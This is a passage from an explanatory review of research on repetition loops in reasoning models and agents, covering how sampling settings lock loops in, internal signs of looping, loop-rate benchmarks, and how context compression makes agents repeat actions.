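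*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) provides some broader evidence that models return to the same wrong idea. It examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems for cases where the model repeatedly resumed from a point it had already found to be wrong. With greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of the failed attempts by DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model and 52% of those by the 7-billion-parameter version. With nucleus sampling, which picks randomly from only the more likely tokens, the figures were 48% and 38%. This looks like the repeated wrong path in the star graph, but it could also happen because the model has no better idea at a hard step.

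Some loops fit neither explanation well. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning models looped more on easy AIME problems than on hard ones. Pipis and colleagues read the responses and found that the models often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." By then there was no hard mathematical step left. Perhaps these models had not learned to stop reliably, but the star-graph experiments don't test that.

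### Repetition makes more repetition likely

Once a loop has started, the repeated text makes further repetition more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* tested this by writing repetitions into the model's input. Suppose a model reads "I love" and gives some probability to "oranges". The experiment measures how this probability changes if the input already contains "I love oranges" once, twice, or up to 100 times.

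The model was a 750-million-parameter Transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, and the test used 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, from books and from randomly chosen words. After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they reached a ceiling. Even the strings of random words showed the effect. The probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were more likely at the start. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which makes it more prone to the effect.

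This is strong evidence for a causal effect because the experiment changed only the number of repetitions, but it doesn't show where the effect comes from. Pipis and colleagues suggest that models learn it from the occasional repetitive document in their training data. They tested a version of this idea on the star graph by replacing 0.1% of the training walks with walks that only bounced between the start and the root. In the exploring version without these walks, the probability of jumping back stayed roughly constant however long a loop lasted. With these walks included, it rose towards 1 in most looping walks.

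The added walks made loops much harder to leave, and one repetitive example in a thousand was enough to have this effect. In the version without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps from the root back to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy fell from 19.83% to 9.95%. The experiment shows only that such examples can produce growing confidence, and real models may also acquire it in other ways.

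### How sampling can remove the exit

If the model picks tokens at random, a small chance of leaving should end any loop eventually. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show why this often fails in practice. Let Qⱼ be the probability that the model, having written j copies of a passage, writes another complete one. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in that copy. If the text already contains k copies, the probability of at least m more is

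Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

If each token in a 20-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model has about an 82% chance of repeating the passage once more and about a 13% chance of repeating it ten more times. If repetition raises each token's probability to 0.999, the chance of ten more copies rises to 82%. The loop then lasts much longer, but sampling will still end it at some point.

Most systems sample from only part of the list of tokens. Under *top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 and discards the rest. If the next token in the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only one left. Once this is true of every token in the passage, the loop can't end. In the example with probabilities of 0.99, the chance of ten more copies rises from 13% to 100%.

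To measure how often models reach this point, Chen and Wang fed eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, passages repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked in this way during the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, but none were when the models sampled from the full list. Because the repetitions were part of the input, as in the older experiment, these figures measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often one begins.

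Lowering the temperature makes locking easier if the software applies temperature before discarding tokens, as the widely used Transformers library does by default. At temperature 0.7, a token with an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock its position under a threshold of 0.9. At temperature zero, the token only has to be the most likely one. This helps explain how a model can loop at a moderate temperature even though softmax gives every alternative some probability.

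### What changes inside the model

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model around the start of a loop. They used GPT-5 to generate LoopBench, a set of 700 problems of types that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and puzzles about who is lying. Their detailed analysis covers Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They distinguish *numerical loops* of repeated digits from *statement loops* of repeated sentences.

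Numerical loops often begin when the correct answer contains repetition. For example, the decimal digits of 1/193 repeat every 192 places. When asked for 250 of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B correctly found the length of the cycle, then got stuck repeating a much shorter block of digits. Statement loops usually follow an impasse. Qwen3-32B, working on a puzzle about twelve people who either lie or tell the truth, concluded that two solutions were valid. It assumed there had to be only one, looked for a mistake, and arrived at the same two solutions again. Soon it was repeating the whole passage word for word.

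Once the repetition starts, the model suddenly becomes much more certain about each next token. Duan and colleagues measure this with *entropy*,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.08. Entropy fluctuates during normal reasoning and drops to nearly zero when a loop begins.

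The entropy is low partly because the loop lasted. When a model samples from its full vocabulary, a 20-token passage has an even chance of repeating ten more times only if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.997. Long loops found in sampled text therefore tend to have low entropy, whatever started them. The sudden drop in entropy is more informative, because it suggests a quick change of state rather than a gradual decline.

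The model's internal activations also become nearly identical from one repetition to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the activations for the same token in successive copies. The *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in exactly the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between them fell almost to zero. This is also partly expected, because many current models encode how far apart two tokens are instead of their absolute positions. When the recent text consists only of copies, a token has almost the same surroundings in one copy as in the next, so the model computes almost the same thing.

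Duan and colleagues found that the ideas begin to repeat before the words do. They averaged the final-layer activations for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the looping responses they plot, the model began cycling through the same few clusters well before it repeated any sentence exactly. The sentences in these clusters were mostly doubts and fresh starts, such as "Wait, let me think differently." This matches the letter-pairing example, where a semantic loop turned into a text loop.

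In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, the frequency of words such as "Wait" and "But" also peaked just before the repetition, as did the model's *attention* to them. Attention is the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Duan and colleagues conclude that this shift in attention drives statement loops. But their data would look the same if the impasse caused both the loop and the repeated doubts, and attention to these words rose only because the text contained more of them.

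They also use attention to explain why loops persist. The models they studied attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. When repeated text fills the recent part, it receives most of the attention, which makes further repetition more likely. This is a plausible mechanism for the self-reinforcement found in *Learning to Break the Loop*, but these measurements are also only correlations.

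### Predicting a loop before it starts

If ideas repeat before words do, it should be possible to detect a statement loop early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell looping sentences from normal ones by their activations. It gives each new sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher the more the sentence resembles those in a loop. Single scores are noisy, so they combine them with a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements, called *CUSUM* (for cumulative sum):

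Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. A sentence that scores above r raises the total, and one that scores below r lowers it, but never below zero. The system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Suppose r is 0.2, the threshold is 2, and an alarm is raised once the total has exceeded the threshold for three sentences. For scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, the totals are 0, 0.7, 0.5, 1.1, 1.9, 2.6, 3.5 and 4.3. The isolated high score in the second sentence doesn't trigger an alarm, but the run of high scores starting at the fourth sentence triggers one at the eighth.

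Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight models with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal responses for each. It caught 64% to 76% of the loops before the repetition began, with an average warning of 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement that the total stay high for several sentences, it caught 72% to 86% of the loops but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal responses.

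These false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where loops are less common than in a test set where half the responses loop. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses will loop, and the detector catches 74% of those and wrongly flags 28% of the rest. It would raise 37 correct alarms and 266 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

The rates are also strangely high given how Duan and colleagues set the threshold. For each model, they took the highest total among 50 normal responses and multiplied it by at least 1.2. If the normal responses in the test were similar, only about 2% of them should have exceeded even the maximum before multiplication. Evidently the calibration responses were not representative of the normal responses in the test.

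Some false alarms may come from reasoning that keeps returning to the same points for a while and then recovers. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), which sorts failed reasoning into types, has a separate category for excessive reconsideration that never becomes a verbatim loop. A detector that responds to repeated doubts could easily confuse this reconsideration with a verbatim loop.

### What happens when researchers interrupt a loop

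Changing something and seeing whether the loop stops gives better evidence about what sustains it. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by deleting part of the *key–value cache*. This cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. When LoopGuard detects a loop, it removes the entries for the repeated text. It keeps those for the opening instructions, a thin sample of the older text and some of the recent text that isn't part of the repetition.

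With greedy decoding and a 2,500-token limit, this reduced the share of looping responses by more than 90 percentage points. The prompts came from a benchmark built to cause loops, which is also named LoopBench but is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues. A response counted as looping if it had little variety in its words, compressed very well and ran almost to the token limit.

The result shows that access to the repeated text keeps these loops going. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the loops more specifically to certain *attention heads*, components of the model whose attention becomes fixed on the most recent text. Deleting the text removes its influence through every attention head, so it doesn't show whether those particular heads are the cause. A more direct test would change only the suspected heads and leave the text in place.

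Duan and colleagues also tested whether inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" could end a loop. They inserted it after 20 repetitions of a block of digits or three of a sentence, using 50 loops of each kind per model. Depending on the model, 58% to 80% of the numerical loops and 58% to 82% of the statement loops ended, meaning that the response finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens. They describe the decoding as greedy in one place and as ordinary sampling in another, which matters because sampling alone can end some loops.

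This shows that many loops can be broken from outside, despite the near-identical activations. Duan and colleagues suggest that the inserted sentence worked by disrupting attention, but they report no comparison with an unrelated sentence of the same length, so the result doesn't show this. A response that finishes its reasoning can also still give a wrong answer. Completion rates were 2 to 8 percentage points higher when they inserted the instruction at the early warning instead of waiting for statements to repeat. With 50 loops per model, that is one to four more responses.

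## Loop rates in written reasoning, and where the 30% figure comes from

Khan and Khan write in the abstract of *The Cognitive Companion* that agents loop, drift or get stuck "at rates up to 30% on hard tasks". The 30% figure almost certainly comes from a test of one small model answering competition mathematics problems in text, without tools. The researchers counted loops but not drift or stuck states. On the harder problems, the model looped in 51% of its responses.

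### From one model to all agents

Khan and Khan cite no source in their abstract, but their introduction makes the narrower claim that models with 1.5 billion parameters enter repetitive states on about 30% of challenging reasoning tasks. It cites "Semantic Looping in Small Language Models", supposedly a 2025 paper by E. Pipis, L. Chen and M. Wang, but part of the paper's identification number is still a row of x's.

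Their summary almost certainly refers to a paper by Pipis and colleagues. It includes that paper's two causes of looping, a preference for easy cyclic steps and errors that persist over time, and its finding that distilled students loop more than their teachers. But the paper has a different title and six authors, none of them called Chen or Wang, and its loop rates count exact copies of text, not semantic loops.

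The matching figure is for OpenThinker3-1.5B, which looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems at temperature zero. Khan and Khan apply this figure to models of that size in their introduction and to agents in general in their abstract. They also extend it from looping to drift and stuck states, and treat an average over problems of every difficulty as an upper limit for hard ones. Even within the survey, 30% isn't an upper limit, since six of the nine reasoning models looped more often, including another 1.5-billion-parameter model at 76%.

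Khan and Khan's own experiments don't provide a rate to replace the 30% figure, because they measured word overlap and quality scores, not the share of runs that looped. The closest figures are in the training examples for their detector, where the judge labelled 10 of 35 steps (29%) as degraded in one session and 3 of 32 (9%) in another. These are shares of steps, not runs, and the agent was running at temperature 1.0, at which most of the looping in the survey had disappeared.

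### The survey of open models

Pipis and colleagues tested the nine reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, or 1,200 responses per model at each temperature. The rates below use their standard rule, which counts a response as looping if it contains 20 copies of a 30-token sequence within 30,000 tokens. To isolate the effect of temperature, they did not use a *repetition penalty*, a common setting that lowers the score of every token already in the text.

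| Model | Source of its reasoning examples | Looping responses at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | OpenAI's o3-mini | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
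| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (the teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |

Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at high temperatures, although the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. The table describes a setting that developers advise against. Like DeepSeek, the Qwen team recommends a higher temperature, 0.6 for Qwen3's thinking mode, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026).

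Ordinary instruction-trained models mostly looped less than their reasoning counterparts. Those in the Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4 families barely looped, even under the looser rule for such models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, but less than the reasoning models of the same families. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The added training made almost no difference to the loop rate.

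To compare hard and easy problems, Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems on each of four exams by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then took the five easiest and five hardest from each exam, giving 20 of each kind. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Since its average over all 60 problems is 30%, the rate for the middle 20 must be about 26%. Measuring difficulty at temperature 0.8 was sensible because at temperature zero, loops would have lowered accuracy, so problems would have looked hard because the model looped on them.

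These percentages are less precise than 1,200 responses would suggest. Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, though in practice it gives a few variants. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue one text five times with greedy decoding, it produced only two different continuations. The 20 responses to a problem may so carry little more information than one. If the effective sample is 60, one per problem, the 30% has a 95% margin of error of about ±12 points. The 38-point gap between hard and easy problems, with 20 problems in each group, has a margin of about ±26 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

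Some of the extra looping on hard problems may also come from length, since hard problems take longer to work through. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a further-trained model seemed to loop 29 times less than the original, but the whole difference turned out to come from response length. A fairer test of difficulty would compare hard and easy problems at the same point in the response.

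The two Phi-4 models, which often failed to stop after answering, were the exception and looped more on easy problems. Pipis and colleagues note that these two were trained on text from o3-mini rather than DeepSeek or Qwen, but they don't test whether that explains the difference.

They also tested the OpenThinker3 and Qwen families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four responses per question at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students more than teachers, so the pattern isn't limited to competition mathematics.

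### LoopBench

Duan and colleagues designed LoopBench to provoke loops, whereas any loops on the AIME are a side effect of testing mathematical ability. LoopBench has 700 problems, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations, often to hundreds of decimal places: square roots digit by digit, long division, and roots by Newton's method. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, shortest paths around obstacles on a grid, and puzzles about what logicians can deduce from each other's answers. Models get a standard instruction to write out every step.

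Some of the problems are faulty, judging by the seven that Duan and colleagues print as representative. One asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the path must avoid every point between start and goal whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. No such path exists, because each move also changes the sum by 1, so the path can't get from a sum of 2 to a sum of 4 without landing on 3.

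In another example, sixteen logicians stand in a 4 × 4 grid. Each can see the other numbers in their row and knows the row adds up to 50, so they could all find their own number by subtraction, yet the puzzle says they fail to for 35 rounds. A model that keeps starting over on these two problems has failed to notice that they are impossible, which is a different weakness from getting stuck on a problem that has a solution.

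A third example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer contains 700 zeros in a row. Duan and colleagues count a numerical loop when repeated digits fill more than 500 tokens, because they say no problem requires more than 500 digits. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, the correct answer would count as a loop.

The open models were run at three temperatures. At 0.1 the models sampled from at most the 5 most likely tokens, at 0.6 from at most 15, and at 1.0 from at most 30. All three settings included a repetition penalty of 1.1. The table gives loop rates on LoopBench, with the two types of loop shown separately at temperature 0.6.

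| Model | Numerical, 0.6 | Statement, 0.6 | Total, 0.6 | Total, 0.1 | Total, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 92.1% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% | 75.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 66.9% | 13.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 24.6% | 41.4% | 69.9% | 20.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
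| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 41.0% | 18.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 46.0% | 20.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% | 62.1% | 25.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% | 53.2% | 47.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.9% | 12.0% | 41.9% | 47.6% | 43.4% |

(For Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.1, Duan and colleagues print a total of 40.0%, but its two parts add up to 41.0%.)

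Most models looped much less at temperature 1.0 than at 0.1. The Phi-4 models hardly improved, because one kind of loop became less common while the other became more common. For Phi-4-reasoning, statement loops fell from 33.4% at temperature 0.1 to 9.0% at 1.0, while numerical loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9%. Perhaps responses that would have got stuck repeating a sentence at the low temperature now reached the long strings of digits and looped there instead.

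The commercial models, which Duan and colleagues ran with default settings, looped less. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 had a total rate of 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.3%, while the highest rate in this group was 23.4%, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Switching reasoning on made statement loops more common in all six commercial models tested both ways, although the total rate fell for Claude and Gemini. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

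Numerical loops affected every type of model. At temperature 0.6, ordinary instruction-trained models had numerical loop rates of 18% to 25%, about the same as the reasoning models, but none had a statement loop rate above 3%.

Difficulty alone didn't produce rates as high as LoopBench's. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, no model looped in more than 10% of its responses at temperature 0.6, and most looped once or not at all. On 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering 285 disciplines, the highest rate was 7.5%, and most models were at or near zero. "Up to 30% on hard tasks" would overstate the rate on these two tests under ordinary sampling and understate it on LoopBench.

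### The same models in both studies

Six reasoning models appear in both studies, and for all but QwQ-32B the AIME rates are far apart.

| Model | Pipis and colleagues, temperature 0 | Duan and colleagues, temperature 0.1 | Duan and colleagues, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
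| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages from Duan and colleagues are based on very few loops. They are all multiples of 3.33%, which suggests one response to each of the 30 problems. If so, the 6.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B means two looping responses, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 22%. Even zero loops in 30 responses wouldn't rule out a true rate of 10%.

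Still, the gap between 37% and 10% for this model is large, and temperature probably doesn't explain much of it. Sampling at 0.1 is nearly greedy, so the model picks one token over another more than 99.99% of the time if its score is a single point higher. The repetition penalty is a more likely cause. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a penalty of this kind suppressed loops in both models tested, though it lowered one model's accuracy by 9.7 points. The counting rules also differ, since Duan and colleagues look for whole repeated sentences, while the 30-token sequence that Pipis and colleagues count can begin anywhere.

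If the penalty is responsible, the lower rates don't necessarily mean that the models were reasoning better. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes larger models that, after a small edit to stop exact repetition, kept correcting themselves in new words until they ran out of tokens. A higher repetition penalty helped more responses end naturally but didn't eliminate the problem. A detector of exact loops would miss a response like the one in which a 31-billion-parameter model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode and wrote along the way that it was looping.

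### Rates in developers' reports

In 2026, developers began publishing loop rates for their own models, usually to show that training had lowered them. Many call these failures *doom loops*. An early example is *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, Liquid AI's January announcement of a 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model that runs on phones. It reports the loop rate after each of four training stages, measured on what the company calls representative prompts. The rate was 15.74% after an intermediate stage that included reasoning examples and 14.98% after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. It fell to 4.32% after training on pairs of better and worse responses, in which looping responses were always among the worse, and to 0.36% after reinforcement learning that penalised repetition early on. Liquid AI doesn't give the counting rule, temperature or token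 limit behind these figures, so they are more useful for comparing the stages than for comparing this model with others.

In July, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reported loop rates for two more small models. An early version of LFM2.5-2.6B looped in 10.2% of its responses to hard mathematics and coding prompts, and Qwen3.5-4B in 22.9% under greedy decoding. Training the models to avoid the tokens that begin a loop reduced these rates to 1.4% and 1%. According to Liquid AI, such training typically starts from rates of 20% to 30%, so 30% is a plausible figure for a small reasoning model not yet trained against looping. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* describes a similar training stage for a larger model, along with a reward that discourages overuse of words like "Wait".

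The most thorough figures are in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners. The Jais team generated one response to each of 3,061 prompts in mathematics, coding and general conversation at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with a limit of 22,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if a passage of up to 1,024 characters occurred at least four times in a row and the copies covered at least 60 characters. This is a much looser rule than 20 copies of a 30-token sequence. Each rate below is an average over the three temperatures.

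| Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After anti-loop training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion (about 4 billion active) | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion (about 23 billion active) | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made looping more common in all six models. In the smallest, the rate rose from 16.5% to 31.1%. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of its responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. After the anti-loop training, its rate rose slightly with temperature but stayed between 1.1% and 1.9%, so a low temperature no longer made loops more likely.

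The final rates may somewhat understate how often the models loop. The test prompts came from the same public collections as the anti-loop training prompts, although no prompt was in both sets, and some were fairly easy, such as school arithmetic. The Jais team doesn't report rates on the AIME or LoopBench, where the same models might loop more.

### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Pipis and colleagues compared models within a family, whereas Duan and colleagues compared models from a mixture of families with different training.

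Within the R1-distilled Qwen family, LoopBench's results support Pipis and colleagues' finding that larger models loop less. At temperature 0.6, the total loop rate is 62% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 56% for the 14-billion one and 50% for the 32-billion one, and the order is the same at the other two temperatures. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* also found fewer loops in larger models' failed AIME 2025 attempts.

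Qwen3's total loop rate, by contrast, is about 30% at all three sizes at temperature 0.6, because two opposite trends roughly cancel out. From 8 to 32 billion parameters, statement loops fall from 10.4% to 4.3%, while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%. Numerical loops also rise with size at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0. Larger models may be more likely to carry out a calculation to hundreds of digits, which gives them more chances to get stuck. Some of their numerical loops could also be correct answers, like the 700 zeros. Numerical loops of this kind are less likely on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

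Across model families, training can matter more than size. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their loop rates on the AIME under greedy decoding are 4% and 37%. Three 8-billion-parameter models have loop rates from 15% to 41% on LoopBench at temperature 0.6. The model with the lowest rate, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is distilled, and Duan and colleagues use it as evidence that distillation doesn't cause looping. But Pipis and colleagues claim only that students loop more than their own teachers, and LoopBench doesn't include this model's teacher under the same settings.

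*Jais 3* provides a cleaner comparison because all six models had nearly the same training. After supervised fine-tuning, among the four models that use all their parameters for every token, larger models looped less, from 31.1% at 0.9 billion parameters to 6.5% at 32 billion. The 36-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, had a rate between those of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. This pattern did not hold in the final models, where the smallest looped least, at 0.2%. Small models may be more prone to loops after learning to imitate reasoning, but further training can remove that disadvantage, at least on prompts like those tested.

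## Why agents repeat actions they have already taken

Raising the temperature ends most text loops, but it doesn't seem to end action loops. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, summarising its history once it exceeded 4,096 tokens. At temperature zero, 57.3% of runs contained an exact repeat, compared with 63.3% at 0.7. Before an agent repeats an action, it has received at least one new observation, and the harness may have rewritten its history. Much of the explanation therefore lies in what the agent's context contains when it chooses an action.

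### When the record is gone

An agent can't avoid repeating an action if its context doesn't show that it already took it. In the CodeGym runs, once the history passed a set length, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary. Qwen3-8B wrote the summary itself and was instructed to keep exact values, results and executed actions.

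With the full history, 29.0% of the agent's runs looped. Summarising history beyond 8,192 tokens raised the rate to 51.0%, beyond 4,096 to 57.3% and beyond 2,048 to 64.7%. Cutting off old text at 4,096 tokens without a summary gave 65.3%. All these runs used greedy decoding and at most 30 rounds. Task success also fell, from 31.7% with the full history to 25.1% with summaries at 4,096 tokens and 20.0% at 2,048.

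Most of the other models tested also looped more with summaries, though usually by a smaller margin.

| Model | Summarised beyond | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 tokens | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 tokens | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 tokens | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1,400 tokens | 34.0% | 36.0% |
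| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1,400 tokens | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,400 tokens | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Gemini models finish in fewer steps, so Chen and colleagues used a lower threshold for them. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were long enough to trigger a summary, its looping rate rises from 33.1% with full history to 61.9% with summaries, a factor of 1.9. This may be too high, because looping can make a run long enough to need a summary. Over all 300 tasks the factor is 1.6. The main text reports a larger factor of 2.9 because it compares all 300 full-history runs with only the 139 summarized runs, and long runs loop more often.

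Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, as its looping did not increase. It already looped more than any other model with its full history, so perhaps it makes little use of that history and losing it therefore has little effect.

To test whether the missing record causes the repeats, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories from 253 tasks. Each came from a Qwen3-8B run that had already been through compression and stopped just before the agent chose its next action. One version of each history contained the agent's latest call and its result, and the other left them out. The agent chose its next action eight times from each version. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record present and 48.8% with the record deleted. The sample deliberately mixed runs that looped with runs that didn't, and weighting the two groups by how common they are gives a difference of 44.3 percentage points.

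This is good evidence that the record of a call keeps the agent from repeating it, since only the record changed. But deleting the latest call doesn't quite reproduce what compression does. The deletion returns the agent to roughly the position in which it chose that call, so choosing it again is reasonable given what it can see. The harness also never removes the latest call, because it keeps the six most recent messages.

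Chen and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to real compression. They took 150 points at which the agent had wasted a step on a repeat, and 80 at which calling an action again was reasonable because an earlier call had returned something different. They varied the context at each point and sampled eight next actions at temperature 0.7. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B repeated the action.

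| What the context contains | Repeat is wasted | Repeat is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| History from before the action first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a note that the agent proposed the action but didn't run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, with a note that also gives the result it would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending right after the action ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
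| Full history without the record of the action | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Deleting an older record also raises the rate of wasted repeats from 16.5% to 53.3%. The record helps the agent tell reasonable repeats from wasted ones. With the record, the agent repeats the action about three times as often when a repeat is reasonable as when it is wasted, but without it the two rates are much closer, at 64.8% and 53.3%.

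Agents repeat calls after compression even when they can easily look up what they have lost. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu et al., 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. MiniMax-M3, an open model, served as the agent and also wrote the summaries. At 590 points where the harness had compressed the history, the researchers restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either from the summary or from the context just before compression. They collected 4,640 continuations.

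When the agent had only the summary, it ran into about 11 more errors per 100 continuations on its first action. Repeated calls rose by about 3 per 100 on the first action and by more on the second, and stayed higher after that. This order suggests that the agent first tries to use something that is no longer in its context, gets an error, and then repeats earlier calls to recover it. Min and colleagues count any call the agent has made before as a repeat, even if it returns something new, so some of these repeats are useful repairs.

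They also measured how much influence recent steps lose when they become part of a summary. They sampled 24 next actions from different versions of the same context and compared how often each action came up. If p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a in two versions, the difference between them is

D = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

D is 0 if the two versions lead to the same choices and 1 if the choices never overlap. If an agent logs in 70% of the time and searches 30% of the time with one version, and does the reverse with the other, D is 0.4.

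Compared with the full history, and after a correction for sampling noise, D was 0.149 when the context held an older summary followed by the recent steps word for word, 0.233 when the summary also covered the recent steps, and 0.289 when the recent steps were missing. By this measure, the summary kept only about 40% of the recent steps' influence on the next action. Min and colleagues can't say how much of the loss comes from facts the summary left out and how much from facts it kept but the agent didn't use.

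*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) ran similar tests with MiniMax-M3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Most compressions caused only some extra work for the agents, but a small number caused severe harm.

### When the record is there but the agent doesn't use it

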